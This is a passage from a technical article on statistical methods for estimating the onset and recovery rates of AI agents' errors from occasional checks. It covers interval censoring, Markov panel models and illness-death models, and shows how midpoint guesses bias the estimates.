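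Comparisons between groups are riskier. Fay and Shaw cite simulations in which two groups had the same true event times but different checking patterns. A midpoint analysis that should have reported a false difference 5% of the time did so up to 19% of the time. An analyst who compares an agent tested every 5 steps with one tested every 20 would face the same problem. *Semiparametric accelerated failure time models with time-varying covariates under partly interval censoring* reports simulations in which 30% of the event times were known exactly. For two of the three effects, the 95% confidence intervals from midpoints contained the true value in at most 0.5% of repetitions. With the interval likelihood, the confidence intervals for each of the three effects contained the true value in between 80% and 97% of repetitions.

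### What the intervals leave open

In the four-run example, Turnbull's method puts a probability of 1/3 on steps 3 and 4 together. The likelihood is the same however that 1/3 is divided between the two steps, so the probability that the error has begun by step 3 could be anything from 0 to 1/3. More runs with the same endpoints wouldn't determine the split, because no check separates the two steps.

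Fay and Shaw give a medical version in which every patient has a check each week. Any two survival curves that agree on days 7, 14, 21 and so on fit the data equally well, even if they differ in between. However, the total probability for each innermost interval is unique, so the curve has a definite value at the edges of these intervals. Fay's software draws a grey rectangle over each undetermined stretch, but by default it calculates values inside the stretch by linear interpolation. A hazard calculated from these values is partly an artefact of the interpolation, so it is safer to report the probability for a whole innermost interval than a hazard for each step within it.

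### Why precision improves slowly

When onset times are known exactly, every run helps to estimate F at every step, and the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Interval data can be much less informative. In the extreme case, each run has a single check, which shows only whether the agent's error had begun by then.

Suppose we have 1,000 such runs, with the checks spread evenly over 50 steps, so only 20 runs were checked at each step. If half of those 20 had gone wrong, the standard error at that step would be about 0.11, compared with 0.016 if all 1,000 onsets were known. The estimator can also use runs checked at nearby steps, but F differs more at steps further away. When check times vary continuously, even the best compromise reduces the error only with the cube root of the number of runs, so halving it takes eight times as many runs.

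Because an agent's steps are whole numbers, the timing of onset becomes easier to estimate once there are enough runs. *Likelihood based inference for current status data on a grid* (Tang, Banerjee and Kosorok, 2012) studies cases that are each checked once, at a time on an evenly spaced grid. It shows that if the number of distinct check times grows more slowly than the cube root of the number of cases, the estimate at each check time eventually equals the share of the cases checked then in which the event had already happened. The estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases checked at that time, which is the same rate as the square root of all cases only if the set of check times stays fixed as cases are added. The cube root of 1,000 is 10, so the estimates would probably behave well with a thousand runs, each checked at one of three or four fixed steps. If the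 checks were spread over 100 steps, the same comparison, which ignores constants, implies that far more than a million runs would be needed.

Most agent runs have several checks, and *Nonparametric Least Squares Estimators for Interval Censoring* (Groeneboom, 2025) reports that the large-sample distribution of Turnbull's estimate is still unknown in general for that case. One conjecture is that the estimate improves slightly faster as cases are added if some intervals are very short, but the paper's simulations with 1,000 and 10,000 cases don't clearly show this. Estimates of smooth summaries of the whole curve, such as the average onset step, avoid this problem, and their error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases. With a few hundred runs, an average is therefore a more realistic target than the exact shape of F.

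### Uncertainty bounds

Turnbull's method calculates standard errors from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its maximum, because a sharply peaked likelihood determines the estimate more precisely than a flat one. In the four-run example, the standard error for the probability of 1/3 is 0.27. Three runs with known onsets would give the same standard error, since the second run's interval covers both candidate locations and doesn't help distinguish them. The method is justified when onset has a limited number of possible values and there are many runs for each.

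A common alternative is the bootstrap, which creates many artificial data sets, recalculates the estimate for each and uses the spread as a measure of uncertainty, but it can fail badly here. In *Model Based Bootstrap Methods for Interval Censored Data*, Sen and Xu (2013) kept the check times fixed and drew new outcomes from the fitted curve. With one check per case, confidence intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only 69% to 74% of the time, and going from 100 to 500 cases hardly helped. The fitted curve rises in jumps, so data simulated from it don't vary as real data do. Smoothing the curve before simulating raised coverage to 88–91%.

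The smoothed bootstrap is probably the best general choice when checks fall at many different steps, but the analyst must choose how much to smooth. For a single check per run, Sen and Xu also mention a likelihood-ratio method that avoids this choice. Fay's package uses an unsmoothed bootstrap with small corrections near 0 and 1, so its intervals may be too narrow for such data. The ordinary bootstrap works for a smooth summary of the curve, as opposed to its value at one step, according to *The nonparametric bootstrap for the current status model* (2017).

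Someone about to start another run may care more about that run than about F. Loots and Coolen (2026), in *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data*, give bounds for the new run, the widest of which require only counting. Of the four runs in the example, two were certainly error-free through step 4 and a third may have been. The new run counts as a fifth with an unknown outcome, so the probability that it is error-free through step 4 lies between 2/5 and 4/5. Loots and Coolen also construct narrower bounds that always contain Turnbull's estimate, but these were calibrated only in simulations, whereas the counting bounds are proved.

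### A constant error probability per step

The simplest alternative to Turnbull's curve assumes that an agent on track has the same probability q of going wrong at every step. The onset then follows a geometric distribution, with

F(t) = 1 − (1 − q)^t.

A run with the interval (L, R] contributes (1 − q)^L − (1 − q)^R to the likelihood, and a run without an observed error contributes (1 − q)^L. A computer can find the best q by trying values between 0 and 1. For the four runs above, the best q is about 0.20.

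If all checks are equally far apart, simple arithmetic gives q, the chance per step that an error begins. Suppose checks come every 5 steps, and of 1,000 such stretches that agents began on track, 140 ended in error. The chance of an error per stretch is 14%, so (1 − q)^5 = 0.86 and q is 3.0%. Dating every onset at the surfacing step would give 140 errors in 5,000 steps, or 2.8%, because it counts some steps in error as steps on track. The gap widens as checks become rarer. With a true q of 3% and a check every 20 steps, the surfacing method gives about 2.3%. Midpoints give nearly 3% in both cases, so they introduce little bias when the hazard is constant and all runs share one schedule.

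The geometric model reduces the whole curve to one number, q, which is easy to compare between agents. The standard error of its estimate falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs. The model also estimates the chance of onset at each step inside the innermost intervals, and predicts what happens after the last check, where there are no data. All of this depends on q being the same at every step and in every run.

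Evidence on that assumption is mixed, and it concerns failure at whole tasks rather than hidden error onsets. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant rate of failure per minute of human working time fitted agents' results on research-engineering tasks well. But Ord later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the hazard probably falls as a task continues.

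*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that this decline may not happen within any task. If half of all tasks have an error probability of 1% per step and the other half 10%, the average hazard is 5.5% at step 1. By step 20, most of the runs still on track are on the easy tasks, so the average has dropped to 2.3%, although no task's hazard has changed. Researchers can distinguish this from a real decline by running the same task repeatedly, but not by running each task once.

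*Beyond pass@1* (2026), by contrast, found over 23,392 runs that several models did worse on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant hazard, it would solve 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it solved only 22.2%. The paper attributes the shortfall to agents persisting in their errors. Persistence alone can't explain it, because the prediction already assumes that failing any stretch of a task fails the whole task. Either the hazard rises during a run or the longer tasks are harder at every step.

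Plotting the geometric curve over Turnbull's is therefore a useful check before relying on the geometric model. In Korley's simulations, Turnbull's curve stayed close to the true curve, while a smooth parametric curve of the wrong type deviated from it, most visibly in the tails. The two curves can be compared only at the edges of the innermost intervals, where Turnbull's curve has a definite value. In the four-run example, the geometric model puts the probability of an error by step 4 at 0.59, and Turnbull's curve puts it at 0.33. The difference of 0.26 is smaller than the standard error of 0.27, so it is no reason to reject the model.

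With more data, we can use simulation to test whether the gap between the two curves could be due to chance. We generate artificial runs from the fitted q with the original check schedule, fit both curves to them, and count how often the curves differ by at least as much as they did in the real data. If that rarely happens, the hazard is probably not constant. A compromise is to let q take one value in, say, the first ten steps and another afterwards, or to estimate it separately for each type of task.

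### The timing of checks

Both estimates are trustworthy only if the timing of the checks is independent of the hidden onset. Fay and Shaw give the example of a blood test that patients are equally likely to take before and after they get the disease. *Non-parametric estimation of transition intensities in interval censored Markov multi-state models* (Gomon and Putter, 2024) gives a looser condition, under which the time of the next check may depend on anything known at the previous check, but not on what has happened to the process since.

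A test suite that runs every ten steps meets this condition. So does a rule that schedules the next check earlier because the last one showed a difficult subtask ahead. The git run arguably meets it too, since the agent would have tried to add its finished site to the repository at about the same point even if nothing had gone wrong, and success would have confirmed that the repository was there. An agent that runs its tests because the latest output looks odd breaks the condition, because the hidden error caused the check to happen earlier. Loots and Coolen's counting bounds hold even then, provided that each interval contains its onset and the next run is of the same kind as the earlier ones.

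## How can error and recovery rates be estimated when a run is checked only now and then?

Turnbull's curve and the geometric model describe only a run's first error, and in using either we take a passed check as proof that no error has happened yet. To estimate a recovery rate, we need a model in which a run can go wrong, recover and go wrong again between two checks. We can use the three states on track, in error and failed if we assume that the chance of each move between them depends only on the run's current state. This kind of model is called a Markov chain.

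At each step, a run on track goes wrong with probability q, and a run in error recovers with probability r and fails irreversibly with probability b. The transition matrix P lists the probability of every move between these states in one step.

| State now | On track at the next step | In error at the next step | Failed at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| In error | r | 1 − r − b | b |
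| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### When every step's state is visible

If we can see the state at every step, we can estimate the rates by counting. Suppose the logs contain 10,000 steps that began on track, and the agent went wrong in 300 of them. The estimate of q is 300/10,000, or 3%. If another 1,000 steps began in error, of which 250 led back to a correct state and 50 to irreversible failure, the estimates of r and b are 25% and 5%. These are the maximum-likelihood estimates. A run that stops at a step limit contributes the steps it completed.

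*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses this kind of count in TraceToChain, a program that turns agent logs into Markov chains. The program describes each step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, and any error code. It then groups similar steps into clusters, such as planning, calling a tool or waiting, and counts the moves between clusters. Every completed run ends in success or failure.

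These clusters describe what the agent is doing, not whether the run is on track, so a move from "retry" to "plan" is not a recovery in the sense used here. The fitted chain instead estimates how likely a run is to succeed within a given number of steps.

The program also adds one imaginary move from each cluster to every possible destination, so that moves missing from the logs don't get a probability of zero. With six clusters and two endings, each unseen move from a cluster with 12 visits gets a probability of 1/20, or 5%. This is higher than the 3% onset rate above, so this much smoothing would be risky when errors are rare and the data set is small.

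TraceToChain's tests of the Markov assumption are also useful for other models. One checks whether the next move depends on the previous state as well as the current one. Another compares predicted and observed times to success. On 15 simulated data sets in which the previous state did matter, the first test always detected the problem and the second never did. A chain can therefore predict how long successful runs take and still be wrong about the moves within them.

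Another test used simulated runs for seven agent frameworks. The fitted chain's predicted success rate by each step stayed within 5.3 percentage points of the rate in runs held back from fitting. A Markov chain had generated all of these runs, so we can't learn from this test whether real agents behave like one.

### The probability of a pair of checks

Estimation is fairly straightforward when every move between states is visible, according to Lawless and Nazeri Rad (2015) in *Estimation and Assessment of Markov Multistate Models with Intermittent Observations on Individuals*. With panel data, we know the state only at separate checks and cannot count the moves between them. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1985) and Kay (1986) developed the standard solution, according to Jackson (2011) in *Multi-State Models for Panel Data*. Their likelihood adds up the probabilities of all the paths a run could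 have taken between two checks.

With q = 0.03 and r = 0.25, a run that is on track now can be on track two steps later in two ways. It can stay on track for both steps, with probability 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409, or go wrong on the first step and recover on the second, with probability 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.0075, for a total of 0.9484. Multiplying the matrix P by itself does the same calculation for every pair of states, and P^k gives the probabilities over k steps.

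Each pair of neighbouring checks contributes one entry of P^k, chosen by the states found at the two checks. Suppose a run passes at step 10, fails at step 20 and passes again at step 25. It contributes

P^10(on track → in error) × P^5(in error → on track).

Multiplying these terms over all pairs and all runs gives the likelihood of the whole data set, and a computer searches for the values of q, r and b that maximize it. The checks don't have to be evenly spaced.

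With b = 0.05, the probabilities over ten steps are as follows.

| State at one check | On track 10 steps later | In error 10 steps later | Failed 10 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 0.881 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| In error | 0.729 | 0.094 | 0.178 |

In the matrix for a single step, a run can't go straight from on track to failed, yet 3.2% of runs make that change between checks because they pass through an error that nobody saw. Jackson describes the same thing in heart transplant patients whose arteries were scanned about once a year. Four times, a patient went from severe disease at one scan to no disease at the next. In the model, they must have passed through mild disease between the scans.

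The entry of 0.881 also includes runs that went wrong unnoticed and recovered by the second check. These make up 14.3% of all runs, since only 73.7% stay on track for all ten steps (0.97^10 = 0.737).

Diseases have no natural time step, so Jackson's version uses continuous time. It replaces P with a matrix Q of rates, and the probabilities over a time t are given by the matrix exponential exp(tQ) instead of P^k. Agent logs come in whole steps, so P^k is more direct for them, although most of the software uses exp(tQ).

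### Working back to the rates

If no error becomes irreversible, b is zero and we can do the whole calculation by hand. Suppose again that q = 0.03 and r = 0.25, with a check every 10 steps. Of the runs on track at one check, the share in error at the next is a = 0.1031. Of the runs in error at one check, the share on track at the next is c = 0.8594. The checks give us estimates of a and c, from which we want to find q and r.

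The effect of a run's earlier state fades quickly. A run that is in error now has a 75% chance of being in error at the next step, compared with 3% for a run on track. The difference is 0.72, which is 1 − q − r. Each further step multiplies the difference by 0.72, so after 10 steps it is about 0.037.

We can calculate the same difference, m, from the checks. Runs that were in error at the first check are still in error at the second with probability 1 − c, and runs that were on track are in error with probability a. This gives

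m = (1 − c) − a = 1 − 0.8594 − 0.1031 = 0.0375.

Since m is also (1 − q − r)^10, we can take the tenth root and get

q + r = 1 − m^(1/10) = 0.28.

The last step is to divide the 0.28 between q and r. Multiplying q by 1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + … + 0.72⁹, which is about 3.44, gives a, and multiplying r by the same factor gives c. So q and r are in the same ratio as a and c, and dividing 0.28 in that ratio gives q = 0.03 and r = 0.25.

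The correct divisor for a and c is 3.44. Dividing by the 10 steps between checks gives 1.0% and 8.6%, both about 2.9 times too low, because most errors in this example begin and end between checks. In 1,000 ten-step stretches that start on track, about 279 errors begin, and only 103 of them are still there at the second check. Among the stretches that pass both checks, about 18% contain at least one error.

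The geometric model assumes that an error lasts until a check finds it, so it doesn't solve this problem. It works well for errors that agents never repair, but applied to the same stretches, it would estimate the onset rate q at 1.1%, which is almost two thirds too low.

### When no rates fit the checks

The calculation depends heavily on m, a small difference between two estimated shares. Suppose 420 pairs of checks begin on track, 43 of them end in error, and another 50 pairs begin in error. The estimates then depend on how many of those 50 end on track.

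| Pairs of 50 that end on track | m | Estimated q | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.098 | 0.024 | 0.18 |
| 43 | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.25 |
| 44 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.30 |
| 45 | −0.002 | None | None |

The true rates would give 43 on average. A count of 44 raises the estimated recovery rate from 25% to 30%, and a count of 45 makes m negative. A real number raised to the tenth power can't be negative, so no values of q and r can then reproduce the observed shares exactly. With samples of this size, chance alone makes m negative about one time in four.

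The embedding problem is the question of whether a chain with shorter time steps could have produced an observed table. *Some Methodological Issues in the Analysis of Longitudinal Surveys* (Singer and Spilerman, 1976) illustrates it with a made-up table of job changes over 12 weeks. Three quarters of the people in one job category move to the other, and five eighths move the opposite way, so m, which is 1 minus both fractions, is −0.375. If people can change jobs only every six weeks, the chain takes two steps and would need a real square root of m, which doesn't exist because m is negative. A chain with changes every four weeks does fit the table, because it takes three steps and m has a real cube root.

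The same loophole exists for agents when the checks are an odd number of steps apart, but the solution requires q + r > 1. A run in error would then be less likely to be in error at the next step than a run on track, which is hard to believe. More likely, the sample is too small or the rates are not constant.

Software may return an answer even when m is negative. In a discrete-time model, the best permitted fit has q + r = 1, which makes each step's state independent of the one before. In a continuous-time model, the fit keeps improving as both rates grow, until the program stops. A very large recovery rate with a very wide confidence interval may therefore mean only that the checks were too far apart.

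Widely spaced checks can still show how much of the time agents are in error, even when they don't show whether the agents make a few long errors or many short ones. The long-run share of steps spent in error is q/(q + r), which we can estimate as a/(a + c) without taking a tenth root. Across the four rows of the table, this share changes only from 11.3% to 10.2%.

Checking more often helps a lot. With a check every 5 steps and the same numbers of pairs, the true value of m rises to 0.19, and the estimate is negative by chance in fewer than one sample in a thousand.

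The chain may still be wrong even if m is positive. A simple test is to compare gaps of different lengths, since the transition probabilities over 20 steps should equal the ten-step matrix multiplied by itself. In the example, about 11% of runs that are in error at one check should also be in error 20 steps later. If the actual figure were 30%, the chain would not fit the data.

Singer and Spilerman describe this pattern in data on American workers. Blumen, Kogan and McCarthy (1955) found that more workers were still in their original industry after 4, 8 and 11 quarters than the one-quarter table predicted. They suggested that some workers never move, but it could also be that all workers become less likely to move the longer they stay. For agents, the first explanation would mean that some errors are never repaired, and the second that the recovery rate falls the longer an error lasts. Comparing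 gaps can reject constant rates, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Runs that end between checks

The three-state matrix assumes that a check can distinguish an error from an irreversible failure. A failing test usually can't, because it shows that the work is wrong but not whether the agent could still fix it. The log does record when the run ended, even if its state just before then is unknown. The illness-death model uses this end time by replacing the "failed" state with "ended". In medicine, the model's states are healthy, ill and dead, and people can die with or without the illness.

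The model matters most for runs that end after passing their last check. For a run in which no check found an error, the likelihood for the first onset used only the chance that the run was error-free at the last passed check. This is reasonable if the run's ending was unrelated to any hidden error. But an agent in error is probably more likely to crash or give up, and if so, the ending is evidence of an error.

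Bercu, Guilloux and colleagues (2025) face this problem in studying dementia in *A regularized multi-state model for covariate selection with interval-censored survival data*. In the French study they analyse, doctors assess people only every two or three years, so someone can develop dementia and die before the next visit. Because dementia raises mortality, treating such people as healthy when last seen and ignoring their deaths underestimates how common dementia is.

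Their likelihood includes both possibilities. Suppose an agent's run passes a check at step 10 and ends at step 20 without a final check. Suppose also that q is 3%, that agents never recover, and that a run has a 1% chance of ending at each step if it is on track and a 5% chance if it is in error.

If the run stayed on track until it ended, its path has probability 0.96^9 × 0.01 = 0.0069, where 0.96 is the chance of neither going wrong nor ending at a given step. If the run went wrong first, the error began at one of the nine steps from 11 to 19 and lasted until the end at step 20. The probabilities of these nine paths add up to 0.0093.

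The run contributes the sum of the two, 0.0163, to the likelihood. The split between them implies a 57% chance that the run was in error when it ended, even though it passed every check. If agents recover at a rate of 25% per step, that chance falls to 34%, because they would have corrected many of the hidden errors before the run ended.

Other runs contribute fewer or different paths. If agents never recover and a check at step 15 had failed, the error must have begun at one of steps 11 to 15 and lasted until the end. If a test of the final state had confirmed that the work was correct, only the paths that end on track would count. For a run cut off by a step limit, the calculation leaves out the probability of ending, since the limit applies whatever state the run is in. Such a run contributes the probability that it was still going, whether on track or in error.

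Ignoring hidden illness can also distort the search for causes. In simulations by Bercu and colleagues, a simpler model that ignored interval censoring tended to select factors that were really linked to death as predictors of illness. Someone analyzing agent logs could similarly mistake a tool that makes runs crash for one that affects how often agents go wrong.

### What the software can fit

Three packages for the statistical language R cover most of these models, but only one of them allows recovery.

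| Package | States | How rates can change over time | Allows recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| msm | Any set of states | Constant, or constant within chosen periods | Yes |
| SmoothHazard | Healthy, ill, dead | Along a smooth curve | No |
| icmstate | Any set without loops | In any way | No |

Jackson's msm package can fit the panel likelihood, including records in which the time of death is exact but the state just before it is unknown. SmoothHazard fits the illness-death model with an interval-censored onset, and HIDeM, by Bercu and colleagues, can also choose among many possible predictors. The icmstate package implements Gomon and Putter's estimator, which extends Turnbull's approach to models with several states and doesn't assume a shape for the rates.

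Gomon and Putter exclude loops because, if a run can return to an earlier state, nobody knows how many times it did so between two checks. Without any assumption about the rates, even an unlimited number of runs can't settle the question. The calculation above avoided this problem only by assuming that q and r were constant.

We could remove the loop between correct and wrong states by giving runs that have recovered a separate state from runs that have never gone wrong, but an ordinary check can't tell the two apart because both are correct when checked. We would need evidence from the steps between checks, such as a file's edit history. For errors that come and go, msm is therefore the practical choice, and its assumption of constant rates needs testing.

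Because msm works in continuous time, it estimates instantaneous rates rather than probabilities per step. With perfect data from the example, it would give an onset rate of 0.035 and a recovery rate of 0.293, both about 17% higher than q and r. The model allows a run to go wrong and recover within a single step, so it takes higher rates to produce the same changes. The package can convert the rates into one-step probabilities by calculating exp(Q).

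The program also needs starting values. One option generates them by assuming that every move happened at a check. This is the same mistake as dividing a and c by 10, but here it only affects where the search starts. Jackson recommends trying several starting points, because the search can stop at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

### Skin sores and malaria

*Estimation of the force of infection and infectious period of skin sores* (Lydeamore, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) estimates rates of onset and recovery from occasional checks, using three data sets from remote Australian communities. People can catch skin sores, recover and catch them again, so the paper uses the two-state model in continuous time, with e^(−t(q + r)) in place of (1 − q − r)^k.

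| Data set | People | Median days between observations | Infections per day at risk | Mean days infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic visits by young children | 404 | 9 | 0.049 | 12.2 |
| Household visits | 844 | 61 | 0.0049 | 20.0 |
| Mass treatment programme | 163 | 119 | Not identifiable | Not identifiable |

The 95% intervals for the length of an infection were 10.2 to 14.6 days in the clinic data and 16.2 to 24.6 days in the household data. The median gap between household visits was three times the length of a typical infection, so many infections must have started and ended between visits. At the estimated rates, m over 61 days is about 0.035, close to its value in the agent example. The household estimate was still fairly precise, probably because the data set had 4,507 observations and some were much closer together.

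The treatment programme had only 626 observations, typically four months apart. Lydeamore and colleagues simulated people with known infection and recovery rates and observed them on the same schedule. They could estimate the ratio of the two rates but not the rates themselves. From the real data, they could therefore estimate that about 30% of people were infected at any time, but not how long an infection lasted.

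They also calculated that the best fixed gap for a future study with 12 observations per person would be 9.9 days at the rates in the clinic data and 24.2 days at the rates in the household data. Both gaps leave m at about 0.27. In the agent example, this corresponds to a check every 4 steps, since 0.72^4 is also about 0.27. The rule applies when the number of checks is fixed. If the limit is instead the length of the run, and checks take little effort, more frequent checks can only add information.

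These recovery rates include the effect of treatment, which was routine in the communities, so they don't show how quickly sores heal untreated. Similarly, if an agent learned of its error from a person or a test suite, a recovery rate estimated from its logs includes the effect of that help and doesn't show how quickly the agent recovers without it.

Malaria researchers have used similar models since the 1970s. Trape's *Estimation of the parasitological incidence and recovery rates* applied the model of Bekessy, Molineaux and Storey (1976) to schoolchildren in a Congolese village, whose blood was sampled at intervals of two days to four months. For *Plasmodium falciparum*, one of the three malaria parasites studied, the estimated rate of new infections ranged from 0.012 to 0.053 per day, and the recovery rate from 0.004 to 0.020 per day.

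If the model were right and conditions were the same in every survey, the interval between samples would change the precision of the estimates but not their typical size. A more than fourfold range in the estimates is therefore a sign that the model may be wrong, although the surveys may have differed in other ways. An analyst of agent logs can run a similar test by dropping every second check and refitting the model. If the rates change by much more than their standard errors, the constant-rate model is probably wrong.

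Castro, Maheu-Giroux and colleagues explain in *Malaria Incidence Rates from Time Series of 2-Wave Panel Surveys* that the classic method suits places with intense transmission and no control measures. Its assumptions fail where malaria is declining fast or is already very rare. An agent's error onset rate could change in the same way as it moves from exploring a repository to editing it. The simplest remedy is to estimate separate rates for each phase, if each has enough checks.

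### The state of the evidence on agents

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a panel-data or illness-death model to agent logs. The closest work, such as the hazard regression in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, uses events visible in the log. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) proposes using signs such as slowing responses to predict agent failures with the Cox model, a standard regression for survival times. The framework allows for agents that have not failed yet, but not for errors that began at an unknown step.

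Duan and colleagues come closest to measuring recovery itself, but their method requires annotating the start and end of each error. A panel model would need far less annotation, since it uses only the state at each check. We don't know whether its estimates would agree with those from full annotation.

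## How does ignoring the uncertain onset distort the recovery rate?

An analyst who doesn't fit a panel model can pick an onset for each error that a check found, then divide the number of recoveries by the number of steps the agents spent in error. The result can be wrong for two reasons. If the chosen onset is too early or too late, the error is counted as longer or shorter than it was. The calculation also omits every error that began and ended between two checks, and those tend to be the errors that agents repaired fastest. Finding the true onset of each error in the data would correct the durations, but the calculation would still omit the errors that no check found.

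### How many errors last until a check

Suppose someone checks a run every k steps and the checks are always right. Errors are rare enough that we can ignore the chance of two between consecutive checks, and an error is equally likely to begin at any of the k steps. An agent in error recovers with probability r at each step.

A check always finds an error that begins at the step of the check itself. If the error began one step earlier, the check finds it only if the agent has not recovered in the meantime, which has probability 1 − r. For an error that began two steps earlier, the probability is (1 − r)², and so on back to the first step after the previous check. Averaging over the k possible steps gives the share of errors that a check ever finds:

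share found = [1 + (1 − r) + … + (1 − r)^(k−1)] / k = (1 − (1 − r)^k) / (kr).

With r = 0.25 and a check every 10 steps, this share is 0.944/2.5, or 38%. Out of 1,000 errors, agents repair about 623 before a check, and the checks find the other 377. In the ten-step stretches used to illustrate the panel model, 103 of 279 errors (37%) were still there at the second check. The share is slightly lower because an onset rate of 3% per step is not quite rare.

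The errors that the checks find are mostly recent, because agents have already repaired most of the older ones. On average, these errors began 2.4 steps before the check, compared with the 4.5 steps expected if they were spread evenly over the ten possible starting steps.

### Four onsets, four recovery rates

Suppose that, once a check has found an error, the log records exactly when the agent recovers, and that finding the error doesn't change the recovery rate. The agent then takes another 1/0.25 = 4 steps on average to recover. It recovers from all 377 errors in a total of about 1,510 steps after the checks. The estimated recovery rate depends on how many steps before the checks we add to that total.

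| Onset set at | Steps counted before the check | Total steps per error | Estimated recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last verified-good step | 10 | 14 | 0.07 |
| Midpoint | 5 | 9 | 0.11 |
| True onset | 2.4 | 6.4 | 0.16 |
| Surfacing step | 0 | 4 | 0.25 |

The true rate is 0.25, so using the early end of the interval as the onset makes agents appear to take three and a half times as long to recover as they do. If the analyst counts an average of c steps before the check, the estimate is r/(1 + rc). This formula doesn't depend on the number of runs, so collecting more data makes the analyst more confident without correcting the error.

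Choosing a random step in each interval doesn't help either. These onsets fall 4.5 steps before the check on average, which gives a rate of 0.12. Even drawing them from the correct distribution of onsets would give only 0.16, the same rate as the true onsets give.

### Why the true onset gives the wrong rate

Even with perfect knowledge of the onsets, the estimate is more than a third too low, because checks miss errors that end before the next check. With a check every 10 steps, a one-step error has a 10% chance of being present at a check, while an eight-step error has an 80% chance. One-step errors make up a quarter of all errors in this example but only about 7% of those that the checks find. The average error lasts 4 steps, but the average error found lasts 6.4.

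An error that began 3 steps before the check must have lasted through those steps, or it would not be in the data. Counting those steps as failures to recover therefore makes the agent's recovery rate look too low. Epidemiologists call such a period immortal time, because a patient who died during it would never have joined the study.

Measuring recovery time from the surfacing step gives the right rate because two biases cancel. It leaves out an average of 2.4 steps from each error, but the errors that surface are also 2.4 steps longer on average than errors in general. These biases cancel exactly only because the recovery rate is constant, so an error that has already lasted 3 steps will take as long to repair, on average, as a new one. If old errors are harder to repair than new ones, measuring from the surfacing step gives too low a rate for errors in general.

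When annotators read whole runs and mark every error, including those the agent quickly repaired, the true onset gives the correct recovery rate. Late labels then make the rate too high, which is the danger with automatic labelling. If every label were one step late, the average measured length of an error would fall from 4 steps to 3, and the estimated rate would rise from 0.25 to 0.33. An analyst therefore needs to know how the errors were selected for the data before choosing an onset.

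Counting from the step where an error surfaces also measures only the recovery rate after discovery. Suppose agents repair hidden errors at a rate of 0.10 per step, but at 0.40 once they have seen a failing test. Counting from the surfacing step then gives 0.40, and counting from the true onset gives 0.16. Neither is close to 0.10, the rate at which agents recover on their own, which matters most to someone deciding whether an agent can work without supervision.

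### What the surfacing step still misses

Even when the estimated recovery rate is correct, counting only the 377 errors found puts the onset rate at 38% of its true value. The agent then appears to make fewer errors than it does, and the undercount is larger when it repairs its errors faster.

The estimated share of errors that agents repair can also be too low. Suppose, as in the three-state example, that an error also has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. Agents then repair 833 of every 1,000 errors. Checking every ten steps divides the errors as follows.

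| At the next check | Errors | Of these, eventually repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Already repaired | 563 | 563 |
| Still repairable | 324 | 270 |
| Already irreversible | 113 | 0 |

A failing test doesn't usually separate the last two groups, so the analyst sees 437 errors. Agents repair 270 of these, or 62%, compared with 83% of all errors. This gap doesn't depend on when the analyst starts timing each error, because the share repaired is calculated without timing.

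### How the bias distorts comparisons

The bias is larger for agents that recover quickly, so it distorts comparisons between agents. With a check every 10 steps, the midpoint estimate is 0.14 for an agent with a true recovery rate of 0.50, and 0.11 for an agent with a true rate of 0.25. The first agent appears to recover only 29% faster than the second, when it actually recovers twice as fast.

Different check schedules can also make equal recovery rates look different. The following estimates are all for the same agent, whose true rate is 0.25.

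| Steps between checks | Share of errors found | Rate from midpoints | Rate from true onsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 61% | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 20% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Using midpoints, a team that tests its agent every 5 steps would estimate a recovery rate twice as high as a team that tests the same agent every 20 steps. The midpoint estimate keeps falling as the gap between tests grows, while the estimate from true onsets levels off at r/(2 − r), or 0.14. It levels off because the agent has already repaired nearly all the older errors by the time of a test, so those still present have lasted only about 3 steps on average, however long the gap.

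### When the recovery time is also a guess

So far the log has recorded the exact step of each recovery. If it records only that one check failed and a later one passed, the analyst has to guess when the error started and when it ended. Placing each at the midpoint between the checks on either side gives an average error length of 10.6 steps and a recovery rate of 0.09. Using the first failing check as the start and the next passing check as the end gives the same result. With a check every 10 steps, neither method can record an error shorter than 10 steps, so neither can give a rate above 0.10, however quickly the agent recovers.

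Guessing the times of two events can have stranger effects. In *Proportional Hazards Regression for Interval-Censored Outcomes With an Interval-Censored Covariate*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) ask whether HIV returns sooner after treatment stops in patients whose virus took longer to suppress. Periodic blood tests show only the interval in which each event occurred. In simulations, they replaced one or both times with interval midpoints and compared the results with those from a likelihood that uses the intervals.

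Both midpoint methods gave biased estimates of the link, and their confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely. When only the time to suppression was a midpoint, the intervals contained the true value even less often as the number of patients grew, because they narrowed around the wrong value. When both times were midpoints, testing more often for the virus's return increased the bias. Li and colleagues attribute this to two errors in opposite directions. Guessing the time to suppression exaggerated the link, mainly because about 28% of patients had not reached suppression by their last test and the analysis used the time of that test instead. Guessing the time of the virus's return weakened the link, and more frequent tests removed only this second error, which had been offsetting the first.

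A study of whether agents that go wrong later also recover more slowly would face the same difficulty. Adding checks after an error surfaces would make the measured recovery times more accurate, but the estimated link between onset and recovery time could still become less accurate if the onset remained a guess.

### Delayed entry

Counting an error only from the step at which it could first enter the data removes the bias from the steps before the check. Statisticians call this delayed entry, or left truncation. Suppose an error began at step 17, a check found it at step 20, and the agent repaired it at step 24. The error lasted 7 steps, but only the last 4 count toward the recovery rate.

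In the likelihood, we divide the probability of what happened by the probability that the error would last until the check. For an error that had lasted a steps when the check found it and d steps when the agent repaired it, this gives

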